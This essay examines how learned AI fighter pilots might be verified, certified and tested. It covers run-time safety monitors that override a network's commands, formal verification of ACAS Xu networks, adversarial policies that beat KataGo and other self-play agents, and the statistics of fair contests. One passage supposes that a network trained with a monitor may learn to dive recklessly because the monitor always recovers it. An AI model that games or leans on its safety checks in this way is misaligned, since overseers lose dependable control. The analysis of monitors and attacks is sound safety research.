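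A program can have some of these properties and lack others. ACAS Xu, for example, tells a drone how to turn when another aircraft gets too close. Its developers had a computer work out the best instruction for each combination of sensor readings and stored the answers in a table of over 2 gigabytes. The table is deterministic, and a computer can check every entry, but nobody could tell from the table why one entry is a left turn and the next is a right turn. A rule that picks a firing distance at random is explainable but not deterministic. Deterministic rules can also combine in ways that surprise the people who wrote them.

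A trained network is deterministic in principle once its weights are fixed, because it does the same arithmetic every time. But Kohler described the X-62A's software as "non-deterministic artificial intelligence". That would be literally true if the agents chose some actions at random, as networks do while they train with soft actor-critic. He may have meant that the software is hard to predict.

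### A difference in the sixth decimal place

Changing the graphics processor turned some of PHANG-MAN's wins into losses, which shows how easily determinism can be lost. Pope and colleagues had packed the software into identical containers (bundles that hold a program and everything it needs to run), so the code and weights were the same on both machines. The outputs differed by only about 0.000001.

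Rounding, the suspected but unconfirmed cause, can make even a simple sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 and adds 0.004, it gets 1.004, which it stores as 1.00. The same happens when it adds the second 0.004, so the answer is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 becomes 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but a network with 12,288 hidden units adds 12,288 products for each output, and different processors may add them in different orders.

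The engineers' remedy was to train all the networks with input values cut off after six decimal places and commands cut off after two. If one processor computes an elevator command of 0.1234567 and another computes 0.1234577, the aircraft gets 0.12 either way. The truncation didn't noticeably weaken the program. In Lockheed's 300-fight comparison, the last version without any truncation won 181 fights, and the two versions with truncation throughout won 185 and 191.

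Truncation makes disagreements rarer but can't eliminate them. If one processor gives 0.1299997 and the other gives 0.1300007, the commands truncated to two decimal places are 0.12 and 0.13, and the difference is ten thousand times larger. If the values are evenly spread, a gap of 0.000001 will straddle a cut-off about once in 10,000 commands. The network sends four commands 50 times a second, so the two simulated jets would begin to drift apart after about 50 seconds. Most fights between good programs ended sooner than that. An air force could avoid the problem more simply by putting the same processor in every jet and testing on that processor.

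Hand-coded rules are also sensitive to tiny errors, though critics often use this finding against neural networks. A rule that changes the jet's behaviour at 60 degrees will give a different command at 59.9999999 than at 60.0000001. The example mainly shows how strongly a close dogfight amplifies small differences. If an error in the sixth decimal place can change the winner, so can a gust of wind, whichever kind of software is flying the jet. Engineers can estimate how often a program will win over a thousand fights much better than they can predict the result of any one fight.

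### What certifiers ask for

Civil aviation authorities accept flight software under the DO-178C standard, whose methods many military programmes also use. The standard suits hand-coded software because a person can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to a requirement. Suppose the jet must slow down when an enemy is in pursuit and within 2,000 feet. One line of code checks both conditions. At the strictest level, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which here takes three tests: one with the enemy in pursuit and within 2,000 feet, one with the enemy in pursuit but farther away, and one with the enemy within 2,000 feet but not in pursuit. The jet should slow down only in the first test.

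A neural network can pass these checks easily, but the results are little evidence of how it will behave. The code that runs the network is a few lines that multiply, add and repeat, so a single test can execute all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no single weight implements "slow down when an enemy is in pursuit". Testers could instead try to cover every combination of hidden units being on or off, but PHANG-MAN's flying networks each have 2^12,288 combinations, a number with about 3,700 digits.

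Certification checks whether software meets its requirements, so it can't correct a bad requirement. The overly broad Patriot rule that misclassified a British Tornado might well have passed. For a learned pilot, the problem starts before certification, because much of the requirement exists only as a reward formula and a set of simulated fights.

In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, who then headed the Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense that there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Kohler said machine learning had historically been prohibited because of its high risk and a "lack of independent control". The X-62A and the modified F-16s got around the prohibition by carrying pilots who could switch the AI off, so their flights didn't establish how to certify a jet with nobody aboard. Military services certify their own aircraft and can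 accept more risk than an airline regulator would, particularly over an empty test range. But someone still has to decide what evidence is enough to let learned software fly the Air Force's new uncrewed jets.

Civil guidance is more developed, though it isn't written for fighters. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal deals with AI that assists people (Level 1) or works together with them (Level 2), and covers systems trained by supervised and unsupervised learning. Supervised learning uses examples with known right answers, while unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data without such answers. Most dogfighting networks learned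 by reinforcement instead, and a network that fights without human help goes beyond Level 2.

EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Its existing guidance for machine learning, Issue 02 of its concept paper, covers only the same two levels. In September 2026, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as proposed. A fighter developer can use much of this work, such as ways to document training data, but doesn't yet have a finished civil standard to follow for a network that flies the aircraft by itself.

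### Proving something about a small network

ACAS Xu's developers worried that certified aircraft computers wouldn't have 2 gigabytes of memory to spare for its table, so they trained neural networks to imitate it. The 45 small networks, which together took up less than 3 megabytes, became a test case for mathematical proof. Each takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five instructions: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

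Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can give a bad answer for an input that lies between two it handles correctly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described a way to check every input in a range at once. The method relies on the simple units in these networks, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Once the program fixes which units are positive, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily.

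A tiny network has one input, x, and two hidden units. One unit receives x, the other receives −x, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. Engineers might want to prove that the output is always positive when x is between 1 and 3. A verification program looks for a counterexample, an x in that range that gives an output of zero or less. Because x is positive throughout the range, the first unit passes on x and the second, which receives a negative number, passes on zero. The output therefore equals x, which is at least 1, so no counterexample exists. The engineers have proved the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

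If the range were −1 to 3, either unit could be on or off, and the program would have to consider the cases separately. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, giving about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by working out which units can't change state and splitting the problem only when it can't make progress otherwise. It often had to split on only about a tenth of the units.

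| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Never says "clear" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | Both proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Gives "clear" a good enough score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Never ranks "clear" worst in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Never orders a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height | No answer in time for the network tested |
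| In a similar case, after "weak left", says only "clear" or "weak left" | False for the network tested |

The researchers decided the 35 failures were acceptable. The networks had learned to favor their previous instruction, so after a turn they sometimes still favored turning when the danger had passed. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy with the original table. Simulations had also found it, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Finding both kinds of failure is a good argument for the method, because it showed engineers specific behavior that they could then accept or correct.

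The proofs took a lot of computing, though. The 41 in the second row needed about 110 hours in total, and one property of a single network needed 50. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids an explosion of cases in the worst case. Their program used rounded arithmetic, which they acknowledged left a small gap in the guarantee. A proof about exact numbers also doesn't automatically hold on a processor that rounds them, as Lockheed's experience suggests.

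Each of PHANG-MAN's flying networks has 41 times as many hidden units as an ACAS Xu network. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) puts an ACAS Xu network at about 13,000 parameters, whereas the connections from PHANG-MAN's hidden units to its four commands alone account for at least 49,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because PHANG-MAN has a single wide layer, so uncertainty can't build up from one layer to the next. Verification tools have also improved since 2017. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* describes Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that searches more efficiently, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Newer tools can handle far bigger networks when the question is narrow, such as whether a small change to one input could alter the answer.

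Specifying what to prove may be a bigger obstacle than network size. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Reluplex can prove only properties that can be expressed with linear combinations of variables. "Below 1,300 feet with the nose down, never push the nose further down" would probably qualify. "Never hit the ground" is much harder because it depends on thousands of successive commands, the physics of the aircraft and what the opponent does. Even for ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the instructions prevents collisions. No one knows how to express "fight well" as a property that such a tool could check.

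When engineers can't prove that an AI pilot is safe, they can search for ways it might fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways a collision-avoidance system could fail. That system, ACAS X, had already cut near-collisions by about a fifth compared with its predecessor in almost six million simulated encounters. A similar search could look for weaknesses in both learned and hand-coded pilots. If it found none, that would be good evidence that the pilot is safe, but the search may have missed something.

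### A monitor around the pilot

In run-time assurance, a separate, much simpler program monitors the aircraft while the network flies and overrides any command that would break a limit. Engineers do not need to understand the network, because they have to verify only the monitoring program and the manoeuvre it uses when it overrides the network.

At each time step, the monitor works roughly as follows:

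1. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and the command the network wants to send.
2. It calculates whether the jet could still get back to safety after that command, using a manoeuvre prepared in advance.
3. If so, it passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, it changes the command or takes over until the danger has passed.

The monitor has to look ahead because a jet can be within every limit and still be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman at the minimum safe distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid getting nearer. They also distinguish monitors by how they intervene. A filtering monitor picks the permitted command closest to the network's, so if the network commands 6 g and the limit is 4 g, the jet pulls 4 g. A switching monitor replaces the command with a planned manoeuvre and returns control as soon as possible.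 A latched monitor keeps control until the jet meets set conditions, which prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth.

The limiter that a human pilot tried to defeat on the X-62A in 2024 blends the two sources of commands. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, its prepared manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The software predicts what would happen if the jet began that turn now, and finds the smallest margin h to any limit along the way. The jet then receives

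(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × safe command, where λ = e^(−βh)

and β sets how early the software starts to intervene. With β at 0.002 per foot (an invented value), the software has about 14 per cent of the control when the margin is 1,000 feet and 67 per cent when it is 200. At zero it has all of it.

In one test, the engineers set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the jet stayed between them even though the pilot tried to push through both. In other tests, the software turned the jet away from a forbidden area while the pilot was steering towards it. Loads exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the simplified model. The jet also bobbed up and down near the floor as control shifted between pilot and software, and the software started to intervene well before it had to. These are small faults in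 a first flight test, but they show that the mathematical guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the aircraft.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor that supervised a neural network instead of a human pilot, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The monitor turned the jet away from another aircraft on a collision course.

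When AI agents flew the real X-62A, they depended on an older system of "safety trips". The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the trips monitor over 200 limits, and that their core dates from the late 1990s and didn't change for the AI flights. It presumably didn't need to, since the trips monitor the aircraft regardless of what is giving the commands. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the trips confine experiments to a small part of what an F-16 can do. If the jet leaves that part, the trips turn off the experimental software and restore normal F-16 handling while the safety pilot still has enough room to recover.

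An uncrewed jet has no safety pilot to recover it, so more of its protection must be automatic. MIT PSAS (2024), a presentation from a system-safety group, describes how engineers protected the uncrewed XQ-58A when learned agents flew it. They trained the agents to stay within limits, clipped any command that was too large, and disabled an agent if the jet left its permitted range of speed or height. The agents also had their own check and could disable themselves. These layers matter because the aircraft and the agents came from separate programmes, and each team could easily have misunderstood the other's assumptions.

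### When to pull up

Ground collision is the clearest case of a limit that a simple program can enforce. Suppose a jet is diving at speed V and angle γ, and the monitor pulls up with a load of n times gravity. The X-62A limiter's flight model implies that, with the wings level and the speed constant, the jet loses this much height before it is flying level:

(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

A jet flying at 800 feet per second (474 knots) in a 30-degree dive needs about 660 feet to pull up at 5 g, since V²/g is about 19,900 feet and the logarithm is about 0.033. The jet may also have to roll upright first. If the roll takes one second and the load takes another half-second to build up, the jet falls a further 600 feet at 400 feet per second. With a safety margin of 150 feet, the monitor must take over at about 1,410 feet above the ground, when the jet is three and a half seconds from hitting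 it.

| Dive angle | Recovery load | Lost while rolling and waiting | Lost in the pull-up | Height at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 5 g | 600 feet | 660 feet | 1,410 feet |
| 30° | 3 g | 600 feet | 1,290 feet | 2,040 feet |
| 60° | 5 g | 1,040 feet | 2,340 feet | 3,530 feet |
| 60° | 3 g | 1,040 feet | 4,440 feet | 5,630 feet |

The delays and the margin are assumptions, and a real system would also allow for changing speed and rising ground. The table still shows why a fixed minimum altitude is a poor rule. A minimum that protected the jet in all four cases would keep it above 5,630 feet even in level flight. A monitor that recalculates the recovery many times a second lets the jet fly low whenever it is safe.

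The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the jet's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If it predicts a crash, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up. It intervenes very late to avoid disturbing a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Soon after the Air Force began installing it in September 2014, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second", an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

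Counts of the aircraft that Auto GCAS has saved differ slightly, probably because they date from different times. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. AFRL says that 75 per cent of F-16 deaths come from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes.

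Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots' lives* describes how the automatic ground collision avoidance system saved two pilots who had blacked out under high g. It took over about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 in the other, and the pilots came round during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. These saves are strong evidence that a written rule can protect an aircraft from whatever is flying it. The organisations reporting the saves developed or used the system, but because the pilots were unconscious when the pull-up began, there is little doubt that the system started it.

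An AI pilot might trigger the monitor more often than human pilots, who rarely do so and don't want to. A network trained without the monitor may be unable to fly on from the position the monitor leaves it in. If it trains with the monitor, it may learn to dive recklessly because the monitor always pulls it out. Engineers could discourage this by penalising each intervention during training.

### Limits that cost something

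Keeping away from another aircraft is harder than keeping away from the ground, which doesn't move. Valpiani told Air & Space Forces Magazine that F-16s and F/A-18s had been in dozens of mid-air collisions over the last few decades. Monitors can also conflict. A ground monitor that pulls up sharply may put the jet in the path of an aircraft above, so AFRL has developed a system that handles both dangers together. Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019, and AFRL later described the combined system as close to entering service.

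In combat, a wide margin can rule out the winning manoeuvre. In the head-on gun pass described earlier, the two jets close at about 1,610 feet per second. Suppose the monitor must keep them 500 feet apart, the other jet flies straight on, and the AI's jet can turn away at 9 g, the F-16's limit. Moving 500 feet sideways then takes about 1.9 seconds, during which the jets close by about 3,000 feet. The tournament's gun zone began at 3,000 feet, so the monitor would force the AI's jet to break off just as it came within range, before it could fire.

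With a margin of 100 feet, the jet could wait until the distance was about 1,340 feet. It would then do about 44 per cent of the damage of a full pass under the tournament's damage formula. But a 100-foot margin is very small when the other jet may also turn. The tactic that won the AlphaDogfight Trials therefore depended partly on having no such monitor, and an air force that requires one should expect a learned pilot to lose some of its advantage.

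Better limiters could recover part of that loss. In simulation, *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (2024) trained a limiter by reinforcement learning and found that it allowed more aggressive manoeuvres than a conventional one while keeping the aircraft within the safe range, especially when the aircraft pitched and rolled together. But this limiter is also a learned program, so engineers who wanted a simple, checkable monitor because they couldn't verify the pilot network would have a second network to verify.

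A monitor can also fail because its data is wrong or missing. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain map, and an enemy can jam GPS. A monitor that keeps the jet at a distance from an enemy aircraft needs to know where that aircraft is, and the enemy will try to hide its position. Algorithms that compare an agent's flying with its simulated performance, like those Lockheed Martin tried in HAVE REMY, might give an earlier warning. A jet that flies very differently from its simulation may have a bad sensor or be in a situation the network wasn't trained for, and software could hand control to a simpler pilot before the jet reaches any limit. But the same warning might go off when the agent finds a clever response to an unfamiliar opponent.

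### Decisions a monitor can't check

The success of monitors has encouraged a compromise on AI pilots, in which a network flies the aircraft and written rules limit what it can do. This resolves concerns about crashes and boundaries fairly well. A computer can measure height, distance to a boundary and load, the limits are easy to state, and the monitor can usually restore safety if it starts a manoeuvre early enough.

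A monitor that keeps a jet within set limits may not catch bad tactics. The jet could waste its missiles or let an enemy get behind it without breaking any limit before it is shot down. If the monitor could calculate which manoeuvres lead to defeat, it could be used to fly the jet well in combat, and the learned network would be unnecessary. The monitor's safe manoeuvre may also be a tactical mistake. The X-62A limiter's level turn works well near a boundary in peacetime, but in a dogfight it would expose the jet's tail to the enemy.

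A monitor can partly check weapon release by blocking shots that a human hasn't approved, shots at aircraft that give a friendly IFF reply, and shots outside a permitted area. Holding fire is always available as a fallback. However, if an aircraft gives no IFF reply, the monitor can't determine whether it is an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed, like the Tornado in 2003. To check that, the monitor would need better information about the target than the AI pilot has, and the pilot should be given that information too.

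If a jet has a good monitor, supporters of hand-coded control can no longer argue mainly that a network might fly it into the ground, because the monitor's written rule would catch that mistake from either kind of pilot. They have a stronger argument on target identification, where an investigator who can read the rules may find out why the software picked the wrong aircraft. On manoeuvring, they have to show that readable rules are worth any loss of skill.

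## What evidence would show that learning is needed

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much skill an air force would lose by insisting on readable rules. Supporters of learned control can point to wins over weak scripts, and supporters of hand-coded rules can reply that nobody has funded a strong set of rules. To settle this, both sides would have to agree in advance on what "needed" means. A reasonable definition is that a mission needs learned control if it beats dangerous opponents by a meaningful margin and no equally safe hand-coded or hybrid program can match it. If a hybrid can match it but a hand-coded program can't, the mission needs some learning, but not a network that does everything.

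Equal safety means that both programs fly under the same limits, and that they break those limits or shoot at friendly aircraft about equally often. Without this condition, a program could win more fights just by taking more risks.

The margin matters because it affects how many jets are lost. Suppose two equal jets fight until one is shot down. A program that wins half its fights loses one jet for each one it destroys. At a 60 per cent win rate it destroys 1.5 jets for each loss, and at 80 per cent it destroys 4. A gain from 50 to 52 per cent raises the figure only to 1.08, which probably isn't worth giving up readable rules for. Planners should choose the margin they require before they see the results.

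Opponents worth fearing include skilled human pilots, the best programs of every kind, and an opponent that has studied the program it is fighting.

The last part of the definition is the hardest to establish, because no experiment can prove that a better set of rules is impossible. Experiments can only show that experienced, well-funded teams tried to write one and failed, and the conclusion that learning is needed would hold until someone succeeded.

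### A fair contest

Suppose a defence agency hired three teams to write hand-coded pilots, three to train learned ones and three to build hybrids. With only one team per method, the contest would mostly compare the teams. Each team would get the same money, time and number of hours with human fighter pilots. The organisers would also have to decide beforehand how to classify systems like ALPHA, whose readable rules were tuned by a machine. A separate category would be the clearest choice.

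All the programs would fly the same simulated aircraft with the same missiles, under the same run-time monitor. Their sensors would have the same faults, such as position errors, delays, and gaps when the enemy jams the radar. The fights would range from gun combat to missile combat at 40 miles, with one, two or four aircraft on each side. The organisers should report results for each kind of fight separately, because learning could win the dogfights but lose the long-range fights, and an average might not show the difference.

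Evaluators would also keep some opponents, starting positions and equipment failures secret until the teams had frozen their programs. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a learned interceptor and classical controllers in the same scenarios, but the learned policy had trained in those scenarios. One stage had very little sensor noise, no wind and an almost stationary target.

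In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024), a network trained against a hand-coded decision tree and then fought eight versions of it, with different rules switched on or off, from 400 random starting positions. The network did well overall but much worse in some conditions. The researchers concluded that it had learned to exploit a rule that protected its opponent's height. Wins can therefore be weak evidence of skill when a safety rule applies to only one side.

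Sun and Tan's simulator could host an unclassified version of the missile-combat contest. It is open source and lets users change the weapons, sensors and opponents, so someone without a defence contract could test a good set of rules against a trained network.

### Replacing one layer at a time

A contest between complete programs might show that learning wins but not where it helps. To find out, engineers could compare versions of the same pilot that differ in only one layer. With two layers, tactics and manoeuvring, each either hand-coded or learned, there are four versions. The win rates below are invented and assume that all four versions face the same opponents.

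| Tactics | Manoeuvring | Wins per 100 fights |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules | 50 |
| Rules | Learned | 53 |
| Learned | Rules | 64 |
| Learned | Learned | 66 |

In this example, learned tactics add 13 or 14 wins and learned manoeuvring adds only 2 or 3, so an air force could keep hand-coded manoeuvring and lose very little. If only the last version did well, the two networks would depend on each other, and engineers couldn't easily replace either one. Engineers have to retrain the learned layer after each swap, or it will lose fights simply because it was trained with another layer that flies differently.

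Game and wargame developers have already built programs this way. *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (2025) describes a shooter game in which two versions of a character shared one behaviour tree. Trained networks carried out tasks such as fighting and searching in one version, and hand-written routines did so in the other.

In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) used learning for the high-level decisions. In their simple simulation of ground combat on a hexagonal grid, a trained network chose which of 49 areas a group of three units should go to, and written rules moved the units and chose their targets. They report that the hybrid significantly improved overall performance. They also observe that reinforcement learning had yet to outperform hard-coded agents in complex combat simulations for wargaming. The result is weak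 evidence about jets because ground units on a grid are so different, but the same experiment would be straightforward to run with an air combat program.

### Opponents that study the program

A program can have an excellent average record and still lose every time to an opponent who knows its weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock scores 50 per cent against someone who chooses at random, but loses every round to someone who has noticed the pattern.

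Exploitability measures this weakness. It is the score the best possible opponent would get against the program, minus the most any opponent could score against perfect play. In a fight between equal jets, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw, an opponent could score at most 0.5 against perfect play. Nobody can compute the best possible opponent for a dogfight, but engineers can freeze the program and train an attacker against it. If the attacker scores 0.8, the program's exploitability is at least 0.3, and may be higher because a better attacker may exist.

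In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time. An attacker in the blocker's place won 86 per cent of the time, after less than 3 per cent as much training as the runner had received. It never stood up, but fell into contorted positions that made the runner fall over. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of the time, so the attack worked through what the runner observed and not by blocking it.

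After more training, the runner cut that attacker's win rate to about 10 per cent. But a newly trained attacker then did at least as well as the first, this time by tripping the runner. A runner retrained only against the attacker also forgot how to play against a normal blocker.

These robots weren't especially good at their games, which might have explained the weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game, and won 99.9 per cent of the time when KataGo chose moves without searching ahead. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The rule blocked this attack and left KataGo about as strong as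 before.

The researchers then trained a second attacker, which led KataGo to lose a large ring of its own stones. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, but human experts have learned its method and use it to consistently beat superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness, as did Tseng, McLean and colleagues in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Between them, they trained KataGo on examples of the attack, put it through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a Go program with a different type of network. Newly trained attackers beat all three programs. The table combines results from both Go papers. More search steps per move make the Go program stronger.

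| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with the rule on passing | None | 100% (1,048 of 1,048 games) |
| KataGo with the rule on passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on more examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
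| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The attacker with the 81 per cent win rate in the sixth row won only 4 per cent of its games when KataGo took 4,096 search steps, although a different attacker won 42 per cent when KataGo took 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

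Fighting games give a similar result. In *FightLadder* (2024), agents learned Street Fighter by league training, in which a program trains against a varied group of opponents. Attackers trained against the frozen agents, which were no longer learning, still won about 94 per cent of the time. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes the same experiment, human players could beat the agents rather consistently with simple strategies, such as defending and using well-timed low kicks.

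### From Go to air combat

An AI fighter pilot would share several features with these victims. Self-play is a common way to train one. Its developers would probably freeze it before deployment, since developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it, according to Gleave and colleagues. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reports that the Air Force plans to buy more than a thousand uncrewed jets. If they all ran the same program, an enemy who found one weakness could use it against every jet until an update arrived.

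KataGo was most vulnerable when it played its network's first choice without searching ahead. This is worrying for dogfighting networks in particular, because Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN always acted on its network's first choice without search.

There are also reasons to expect attacks on a fighter to be harder. The researchers could run the victim's network as often as they liked, while an enemy would have to steal the software, capture a jet or build a good imitation. An attacker in the air also has to survive, and a jet that flies strangely to confuse a network may get shot down. Gleave and colleagues' attacker faced a similar constraint in a sumo game, where it lost if it fell over. It had to adopt a steadier strategy, and it did worse than normal opponents against two of the three victims.

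An attack may also work better when the opponent controls more of the victim's inputs. The attack on sumo robots was much less effective when the attacker's body supplied 15 of the victim's inputs instead of 24. One opposing jet supplies perhaps a dozen, such as its position, speed and attitude, which suggests that an AI pilot in a simple dogfight would be fairly hard to attack this way. Decoys, jamming and extra aircraft would give an enemy many more inputs to manipulate. But results from two kinds of robot are weak evidence for a general rule.

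The closest flying example is *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025), in which a 40-gram drone learned to chase another that was learning to escape. Over 13 generations, each side trained against a frozen group that included its opponent's earlier versions. This produced better all-round performance than training only against the latest opponent, and the policies worked on real drones in 42 flights without further training. The method is promising for fighters, but an agent that does well against opponents from its own training programme may still lose to a new attacker, as KataGo did.

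The contest should put hand-coded pilots through the same test. They may well do worse at first, since a trained attacker can easily find a fixed rule. The organisers would give each attacker the same amount of computing and report how its win rate changed as that amount grew. Human fighter pilots should also get a week to try to beat each frozen program, because people found ways to beat both the Go and the Street Fighter agents.

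After the first attack, each team could have two weeks to repair its program. The organisers would then train another attacker and repeat all the old tests. This would test the claim by supporters of rules that faults in readable code are easier to fix, and the expectation among supporters of learning that retraining is faster than rewriting. The old tests would also show whether a repair had left a program less able to fight ordinary opponents.

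### How many fights are enough

The program beat the human pilot 5–0 in the AlphaDogfight Trials. In a one-sided test with 95 per cent confidence, this result supports only a win probability above about 55 per cent (0.55⁵ is about 0.05). A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that the program is worse than the pilot, lowers the limit to 48 per cent and so can't rule out an even match. The 1,048 straight wins against KataGo support a win probability above 99.7 per cent in the one-sided test.

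The same arithmetic applies to safety. Even if the X-62A's first 21 flights had all tested one unchanged program without a failure, the program's failure rate could still be as high as about 13 per cent, since a program with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 21 flights without a failure (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the team would need 299 flights without a failure.

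For a comparison between two programs, the number of fights depends mainly on how small a difference the organisers want to detect. If the true win rate is p and they want to tell it from 50 per cent, they need about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

decisive fights. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between equal programs to 5 per cent, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

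| True win rate | Decisive fights needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Draws don't count, so if a third of fights end in a draw, 194 decisive fights require 291 in total.

Those figures are for two programs that fight each other, which isn't enough of a test. In Go, the attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. A learned pilot might likewise beat the best hand-coded one but do worse than it against humans. The organisers should therefore also compare how both programs do against the same third opponent. Telling a 60 per cent win rate from a 50 per cent one then takes about 388 decisive fights for each program, because both rates have to be estimated.

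Published comparisons are often much smaller. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* gives success rates of 80 per cent for its learned agent, 77 per cent for the game-theory method and 64 per cent for a standard learned agent, from 50 runs each. The 3-point gap between the first two has a margin of error of about 16 points, and confirming it would take about 2,900 runs per method. The standard learned agent scored below the game-theory method, which uses no learning, but 50 runs are too few to establish that difference either.

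More fights don't help much if they are too similar. If 194 fights are spread over ten opponents, and results against the same opponent have a correlation of 0.1, the fights provide about as much information as 68 independent ones. Training results also depend partly on luck, so each learning team should train its network several times from scratch and report every result, not only the best.

### Results that should change minds

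Supporters of hand-coded rules should concede some of their case if learned pilots from several teams beat the best rule-based pilots at least 60 per cent of the time in unseen scenarios, with noisy sensors and both sides under the same monitor. New attackers should also do no better against the learned pilots. The evidence would be stronger if the rule-writing teams had another year and still couldn't match them. A win in long-range fights between groups of aircraft should count for more than a win with guns, because air forces mostly expect long-range group combat.

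Supporters of learned control should weaken their claim if the best hand-coded rules came within a few points of the learned controller, or if its advantage disappeared once the monitor blocked close head-on passes. They should also be concerned if attackers kept beating each repaired network while the repaired rules withstood attack. If the layer swaps showed that learning helped only with aiming a gun, the case for it would apply to only a small part of air combat.

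The evidence is quite likely to support learning for some tasks but not others. Learning might be worth having for tactics against several opponents but unnecessary for flying the jet, which would favour hybrid control. Another win over a script that just chases the nearest jet should not persuade anyone that learning is needed, nor should another successful flight by a learned agent if no hand-coded agent flew the same mission.

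### What the Air Force's programmes could supply

Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), DARPA's successor to Air Combat Evolution, is the programme best placed to collect this evidence. In 2022, DARPA asked companies to propose AI agents for live missile combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022). DARPA's *AIR* page lists two technical aims: to build fast, accurate models that capture uncertainty and improve as data comes in, and to develop algorithms that let several aircraft carry out tactics together in a changing fight. The agents will fly on crewed F-16s before moving to an uncrewed jet.

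Aerospace America describes a plan for test flights that covers much of the contest proposed here. AI agents will fly the VENOM F-16s in dogfights first, then one-on-one at increasing distances, then two against two and four against four. A new human pilot may need one to two years to become proficient at four-against-four combat. The agents will use the same sensors as the rest of the F-16 fleet and will face electronic warfare and simulated missiles. DARPA plans to test several agents in flight.

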